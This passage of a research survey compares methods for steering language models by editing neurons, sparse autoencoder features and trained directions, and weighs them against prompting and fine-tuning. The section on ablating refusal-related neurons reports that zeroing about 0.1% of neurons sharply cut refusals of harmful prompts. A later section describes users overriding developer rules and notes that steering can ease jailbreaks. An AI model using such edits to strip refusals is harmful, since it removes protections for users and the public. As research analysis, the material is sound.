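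Deciding how much to change a neuron should depend on what else it does. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, build this trade-off into the edit, which covers every neuron in the MLPs. For each neuron j, they compute gⱼ, the rate at which scaling the neuron up makes selected words more likely, such as the opening of a refusal. They also compute a cost Fⱼ, which measures how much scaling the neuron disturbs the model's predictions on general text. They then choose the changes Δⱼ that solve:

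maximise Σ gⱼΔⱼ while keeping ½ Σ FⱼΔⱼ² ≤ ε

Here ε is the limit on total side effects across all neurons. The solution makes each Δⱼ proportional to gⱼ / Fⱼ. If two neurons both have a gradient of 2 but have Fⱼ values of 1 and 4, setting ε to 0.01 gives them factors of 1.13 and 1.03. A negative gradient gives a factor below 1. Multiplying each neuron's write vector by its factor has the same effect as scaling its activation, so developers can store the edit in the weights and run the model at normal speed.

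The neurons share a budget, but the calculation treats their effects as independent, so it would underestimate the disturbance from changing two neurons with nearly the same output. It also relies on gradients computed on the unmodified model, as does the initial selection in Ernst and colleagues' method.

Wu and colleagues report large effects. In Qwen3 4B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench fell from 15.5% to 1.8%, while average accuracy on three general benchmarks dropped by 1.1 percentage points. The share of prompts with toxic continuations fell from 19.2% to 1.0%, with no loss of general accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the hallucination rate on TruthfulQA fell from 17.8% to 0.8%. Across the models and behaviours they tested, they report that their method controlled behaviour as well as or better than contrastive activation addition, fine-tuning and other neuron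 methods, with less damage to general ability.

Eswar and colleagues found that neuron edits can make a model refuse harmless requests that look harmful, but none of the three general benchmarks focuses on such requests. The toxicity and hallucination edits also used examples from the same datasets as their tests, so those results provide little evidence of whether the edits would work on other kinds of text. A model often has the right answer available on TruthfulQA, which may be why the edit succeeded there when Vankadaru and colleagues got almost no effect on medical exam questions.

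Scaling each neuron by its own factor has also helped in models that process images. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) compared this with amplifying all the neurons by the same factor, on tasks such as captioning and answering questions about pictures. On every task in both models tested, separate factors worked better than a shared one, and adjusting the chosen neurons worked better than adjusting random ones.

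### Ablating neurons involved in refusal

Some of the strongest results from 2026 come from zeroing neurons. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) compared neuron ablation with contrastive activation addition on eight instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, to measure how much each edit reduced refusal of 100 harmful prompts.

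Ablating 0.1% of MLP neurons cut refusals by more than half in six of the eight models, with reductions ranging from 36% to 98% across all eight. Text quality stayed above 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and average accuracy on MMLU stayed within a point of normal. The steering vector reduced refusals by a comparable amount at moderate strength, but text quality fell sharply at higher strengths. At full strength, quality was below 0.6 in six models and MMLU accuracy dropped almost to zero.

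The full-strength comparison is unfair. Full-strength ablation sets an activation to zero, which usually changes the hidden state only slightly, while full-strength steering adds the whole vector, which can change it much more. The two edits performed similarly when steering was moderate, which is a more informative result.

The quality score is one minus the share of repeated word sequences. It detects when a model repeats itself, but a fluent answer that is irrelevant or wrong would still get a perfect score. The MMLU results are better evidence that ablation left the models largely intact.

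The refusal scores are also unreliable, because a program assigned them by searching for typical refusal phrases. With strong steering, it classified broken text from two Qwen models as refusals almost every time. The unmodified Llama 3.2 1B refused 43% of the prompts in one experiment and 90% in another. Herring and colleagues attribute such differences to using fewer examples to find the neurons, but that cannot explain a difference in an unedited model.

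They also had a language model judge how far each answer complied. On this stricter measure, scores rose by an average of 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models. Refusals fell by between 44% and 79%, far more than these scores rose, particularly for Llama.

*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) shows that ablating neurons can change how a model refuses without changing whether it refuses. Ablating about 50 neurons changed the form of the response to 80% of 520 harmful prompts, but the model gave harmful help on only three, each time with a disclaimer. Counting keywords could easily lead a researcher to mistake this change in form for a change in whether the model refuses. The effect varied by model family, and ablation had no effect in Gemma.

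Amplifying neurons can improve an ability that zeroing them harms. In experiments on sycophancy in Qwen3.5 2B, zeroing 20 neurons stopped the model from giving in when a user disputed a correct answer, which it had previously done in 37% of 30 conversations. But the edited model also became worse at correcting false claims in a single exchange. Doubling the activations of ten of these neurons instead raised its rate of factual correction from 52% to 88% on 200 prompts. The same neurons therefore contributed to both the sycophancy and the ability to correct false claims.

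### What made the difference

Better selection has the most consistent support. On Gemma 2 9B, Feng and colleagues' edit raised average accuracy by 5.8 percentage points with chosen dimensions and by only 0.9 with random ones. The choice between sensible scores mattered less, since ranking dimensions by their difference in activation still raised accuracy by 4.9 points. Selection can also explain part of the weak result on toxicity. The researchers had ranked neurons by the direction of their write vectors, and many of the top ones were barely active.

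There is much less evidence for choosing neurons jointly. Only Ernst and colleagues accounted for interactions between edits when searching for units, and they adjusted the strengths at the same time. Liu and colleagues found almost no interaction between neurons in Qwen3 4B. The effect of ablating two together differed from the sum of their separate effects by about 2%. These findings are compatible because neurons in the same layer compute their activations from the same input and so don't influence each other, whereas Ernst and colleagues paired units from different layers and made larger changes to them. Interactions probably matter most for strong edits spread over several layers.

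Giving each unit its own strength helps, but the measured benefit varies. In Feng and colleagues' tests, replacing individual strengths with a common one lowered performance by 0.9 points. Being able to increase an activation or reverse its sign may matter more. In Llama, much of the achievable reduction in toxicity required pushing activations away from zero, which ablation cannot do. Many of the new edits are also larger than zeroing, which changes an activation by its own size. AUSteer can change it by a dozen times that.

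The behaviour being controlled explains some of the contrast. The most impressive results with small sets involve outputs that depend on one or a few tokens, such as a verb form, a capital city, a yes-or-no answer or the start of a refusal. On AxBench, where the concept has to appear throughout an answer, Ernst and colleagues needed about a thousand units to match the best steering methods.

The toxicity results come closest to a direct comparison with the earlier failures. Wu and colleagues nearly eliminated toxicity by scaling MLP neurons, so neurons can evidently be used to control it. But their edit adjusts all the neurons in the model, as the small-shift method did, so it is not evidence that switching off a few would work.

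## Sparse autoencoder features, and steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of units from a model's activations. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for a single concept, and they can turn the units up or down as they would neurons. But in a 2025 comparison, steering with these units did much worse than prompting.

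### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder works in two steps. The encoder turns the hidden state h into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

z = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = Σ zᵢdᵢ + c

The function σ sets small values to zero. Each zᵢ is the activation of one feature, and dᵢ is the direction that the feature contributes. Training minimises a sum of two terms:

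‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second rewards using few features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used autoencoders with about 131,000 features, of which only about 10 were active at a time. Training needs no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents, usually by asking a language model to describe the texts that activate it.

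A feature resembles a neuron because it has a single activation for each token, and changing that activation moves the hidden state along a fixed vector. It also resembles a steering direction because it can combine contributions from many neurons and attention heads. There can be far more features than the hidden state has dimensions, so editing one feature can disturb others.

### Clamping a feature

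To steer with a feature, researchers often clamp it, which means holding its activation at a chosen value α on every token. They record the reconstruction error h − ĥ, decode the features with the new activation in place, and add the error back. Everything except the edited feature cancels:

h′ = h + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

Clamping a feature to α = 100 adds 100dᵢ on a token where the feature is inactive and 70dᵢ where its activation is already 30. Clamping is therefore activation addition adjusted for how much of the feature is already present. Clamping to zero subtracts zᵢdᵢ, just as zeroing a neuron subtracts its contribution.

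In 2024, Anthropic clamped features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. In the best-known example, clamping a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model turn its answers towards the bridge. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that this was a qualitative demonstration, without systematic measurements or a comparison with other methods.

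Anthropic also published a case study that year on using features to reduce social bias. Later papers cite it for finding that stronger steering harmed the model's abilities and that the texts that activated a feature were an unreliable guide to how the feature affected the output.

### The AxBench comparison

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested whether such methods could compete with ordinary ways of controlling a model. They used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and took 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model wrote another 72 without it.

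In the steering test, the model received ordinary instructions, and the method had to get the concept into the model's answer. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Each concept had ten instructions. Wu, Arora and colleagues used five to choose among 14 steering strengths and the other five to compute the final score.

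They also tested detection, meaning how well each method recognised the concept in a text. A detection score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages were:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B only, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
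| Autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1 trains one direction for detection and steering together. LoReFT, the second-best method, counts as fine-tuning here, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains an edit to the hidden states of the prompt. This edit is more complicated than adding a vector.

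The probe was nearly the best detector but close to the worst at steering. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The studies of hallucination neurons found the same gap between detecting a behaviour and controlling it.

Even a score of 0.165 may overstate what the features achieved. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested unsteered models on 50 AxBench concepts and reported scores between 0.159 and 0.169, because some concepts appear in answers without steering. The models and concepts were not all the same, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the average autoencoder feature did little better than no steering.

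The test also put the autoencoders at a disadvantage when a feature's automatic label was wrong, because the researchers were then using that feature to produce a concept it did not represent. The trained methods did not have this problem, because they learned from examples written to fit the label. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels account for at least part of the result.

### Choosing features by their effect

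Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been picking the wrong features for steering. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it did nothing useful at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. Amplifying a feature in layer 22 made the model write coherently about a girl's hair.

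The test for output features starts with the 20 tokens that score highest when a feature's direction is multiplied by the output matrix. The feature is then amplified once, on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", to measure how far the best-ranked of those tokens rises in rank and probability. Input features were common in the first half of the network and output features in the last third, and few features were both.

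On AxBench, they kept only features that passed a threshold on this output score:

| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, repeated without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, filtered by output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement in steering, but much of it was present before they filtered any features. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher unfiltered scores. Filtering itself improved those scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose features failed the test, while the other methods had to attempt all 500 concepts. The result shows that one can predict which features will steer well, which is useful,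 but it doesn't help someone whose concept has no good feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels instead. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum that also passed a low threshold on Arad and colleagues' output score. In Gemma 2 9B, features from several forums steered about as well as the published LoRA score, but worse than prompting. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement seems to come from better labels. Here too, the researchers chose concepts to suit the features, and the LoRA score came from a different set of concepts.

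Combining features may also help. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) tested answers written for different levels of learning, such as understanding or evaluating. At the "understand" level, optimising sparse features scored 0.950 on AxBench's scale, against 0.752 for contrastive activation addition. But a dense version scored 0.907, so most of the gain did not depend on sparsity.

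### Steering catches up on small models

The larger improvements since AxBench have come from training steering vectors better. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced a training objective called RePS. It uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. When the vector is added, training makes the answer with the concept more likely relative to the other. When the direction is removed, training does the reverse. The removal step is a one-sided form of directional ablation:

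h′ = h − max(0, h · w) w / ‖w‖²

It leaves negative projections alone, so it cannot backfire by raising them to zero.

Unlike DPO, RePS does not use a reference model to keep the steered model close to its normal behaviour. Wu, Yu and colleagues reason that steering is often meant to produce text that an unsteered model would almost never write, such as a remark about the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. An earlier objective that used a reference model scored only about 0.2 on AxBench.

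*HyperSteer* took a different approach, training one network to produce a steering vector from a written description of the concept. The table compares these methods at layer 20, together with the prompt-imitating vectors that Heyman and Vandeputte trained for every layer:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| One vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
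| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompt-imitating vectors, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The last method beat prompting in both models, although its answers in the 2B model were noticeably less relevant to the instruction. HyperSteer's small lead may not extend to new concepts. *HyperSteer* (2025) reports that on concepts outside its training data, the network did better than vectors trained on those concepts but slightly worse than prompting. Ernst and colleagues' edits to attention units, described in the previous section, scored about as well as recent trained directions.

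Prompting may still have the advantage in larger models. In tests on 100 concepts, a RePS vector scored 1.230 in Gemma 3 12B and 1.269 in Gemma 3 27B, while prompting scored 1.486 and 1.547. Both methods improved with model size, but the vector still reached only 82% to 83% of prompting's score, the same proportion as in the two smaller models above. Heyman and Vandeputte did not run AxBench on models this large, so it is unclear whether their lead would hold.

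A method can also score well on average while producing a lot of poor text. When *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* added minimum ratings for fluency and relevance, strict minimums lowered the scores of the strongest steering methods most.

### Coordinates, features and trained directions

AxBench tests whether a method can add a concept. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an edit can change one fact and leave related facts alone. For example, the researchers give a model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replace part of its hidden state at "Paris" with the matching part from a sentence about Tokyo. If the edit changes only the continent, the model should answer "Asia" but still give French as the language spoken in Paris.

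The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The tests covered cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations in Llama 2 7B, using either new entities or new wordings:

| Part of the hidden state replaced | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Single coordinates | 52.2% | 49.8% |
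| Single coordinates, also trained to spare other facts | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Trained directions | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Trained directions, also trained to spare other facts | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An edit that did nothing would score 0% for changing the target and 100% for preserving the rest, for an average of 50%. The autoencoder features scored slightly below that, and the single coordinates barely above it. Even the best method fell well short of reliably changing the target while preserving the rest. None of the supervised methods fully separated certain pairs of facts, such as a city's country and language.

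The ranking partly reflects how directly each method was trained for the test. Huang and colleagues trained the coordinates and directions on the effect of the edit. They trained the autoencoder only to reconstruct hidden states, then picked features with a classifier, a method that Arad and colleagues' results suggest is a poor way to choose them. *SAEBench* (2025) later adapted the test so that training selects which features to swap. The trained "direction" is also a set of directions. The best method could do well with roughly 160 of them, about 4% of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions.

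*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, found a similar ranking on other tasks: completing sentences with the right name, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. In one of its two tracks, researchers try to find the part of a hidden vector that holds a particular variable, such as the answer's position in a list. They then replace that part with its value from another prompt and check whether the output changes as predicted. Trained directions did best, and autoencoder features did no better than the vector's ordinary coordinates. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) report substantial gains from nonlinear methods in a later competition on the same benchmark, so some variables may not lie along straight directions.

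Both benchmarks use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of a hidden vector, so they provide little evidence about neurons inside the MLP. Arora and colleagues provide better evidence with their verb-agreement circuits, in which well-chosen neurons matched autoencoder features.

### Judging an explanation by whether it gives control

Bhalla and colleagues propose that all interpretability methods should have to pass this kind of test. If a method labels part of a hidden state "references to Paris", turning that part up should make the model write about Paris without ruining the text. To compare methods fairly, they measured how far each edit moved the hidden state.

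In tests on simple topics in four models, the logit lens steered better than autoencoders, probes and steering vectors, but it often made the output less coherent, and prompting worked better still. The logit lens uses the model's output matrix to read a hidden state as a set of token scores. Steering with it involves raising one token's score and converting the scores back into a hidden state. The topics were concrete and could be expressed in a few words, which suits a method based on tokens.

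A successful edit is good evidence that a feature's label describes something the model uses. A failed edit is harder to interpret, since the label may still be accurate. For example, the feature that detected "primary" was accurately labelled but useless for steering, because its role was to detect text in the input.

### When an internal edit is worth using

Prompting requires no access to the model's internals, and anyone can read and revise a prompt. Editing the internals is therefore worthwhile only if it has some advantage over prompting.

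The best evidence concerns users who try to override the developer's instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues gave Gemma models 20 rules about what to avoid in their answers, then had users tell the model to ignore them. The scores combine obeying the rule, following the rest of the request and fluency, on a scale from 0 to 2:

| How the rule was applied | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
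| Instruction after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Steering vector trained with RePS | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The written rules failed more often in the larger model, probably because it was better at following the user's instructions too. A user's instructions cannot remove a steering vector, but the advantage of steering depends on the attack. When users instead filled the prompt with examples of rule-breaking, steering did about as well as an instruction placed after the user's message, though that instruction sometimes leaked into the answer. Without an explicit attempt to override the rule, prompting suppressed concepts better than steering, scoring 1.258 to 1.031 in the 27B model. Goyal and Daumé found that steering can also make a model easier to jailbreak.

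There is much less evidence that steering helps with traits that are hard to put into words. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to write at one of three reading levels. Prompting hit the right level 37% of the time, close to chance, while raising the scores of words typical of that level succeeded 85% of the time. But they used a base model not trained to follow instructions, which makes prompting look weak, and their method edits the output scores rather than the hidden state. Reading level is also easy to describe. A convincing test would need a trait that people can recognise in examples but that a capable instruction-following model cannot produce from a description, and none of the studies here includes such a trait.

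Steering can still add to what a prompt achieves. Heyman and Vandeputte gave four models formatting instructions, then tested the effect of also steering them at one layer. Adding steering raised accuracy from 72.5% to 89.8% in Phi-3 mini, from 61.8% to 85.5% in Mistral 7B and from 85.7% to 93.1% in Gemma 2 9B. Coherence fell by six points in Mistral and hardly at all in Gemma.

Lower cost is a plausible advantage of steering, but the evidence is indirect. A prompt gives the model extra tokens to process, while adding a fixed vector takes almost no computation. Preparing the vector is also cheap. The training data for one AxBench concept costs less than a cent at the price Wu, Arora and colleagues give for generated examples. Autoencoders cost far more to train, though one autoencoder supplies thousands of features. Fine-tuned LoRA weights add no computation when the model runs once a developer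 has merged them into it, but a service that offers many behaviours has to keep swapping them. None of these studies measured how much a developer would save by replacing a prompt with a vector.

The case for steering features in audits rests mostly on argument rather than experiment. An auditor could clamp a feature to check whether its label is right, which reading the activations alone cannot establish. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest doing this in safety audits, but they did not try it. They are less enthusiastic about steering as a product, and describe it as "controlled damage" to the model.
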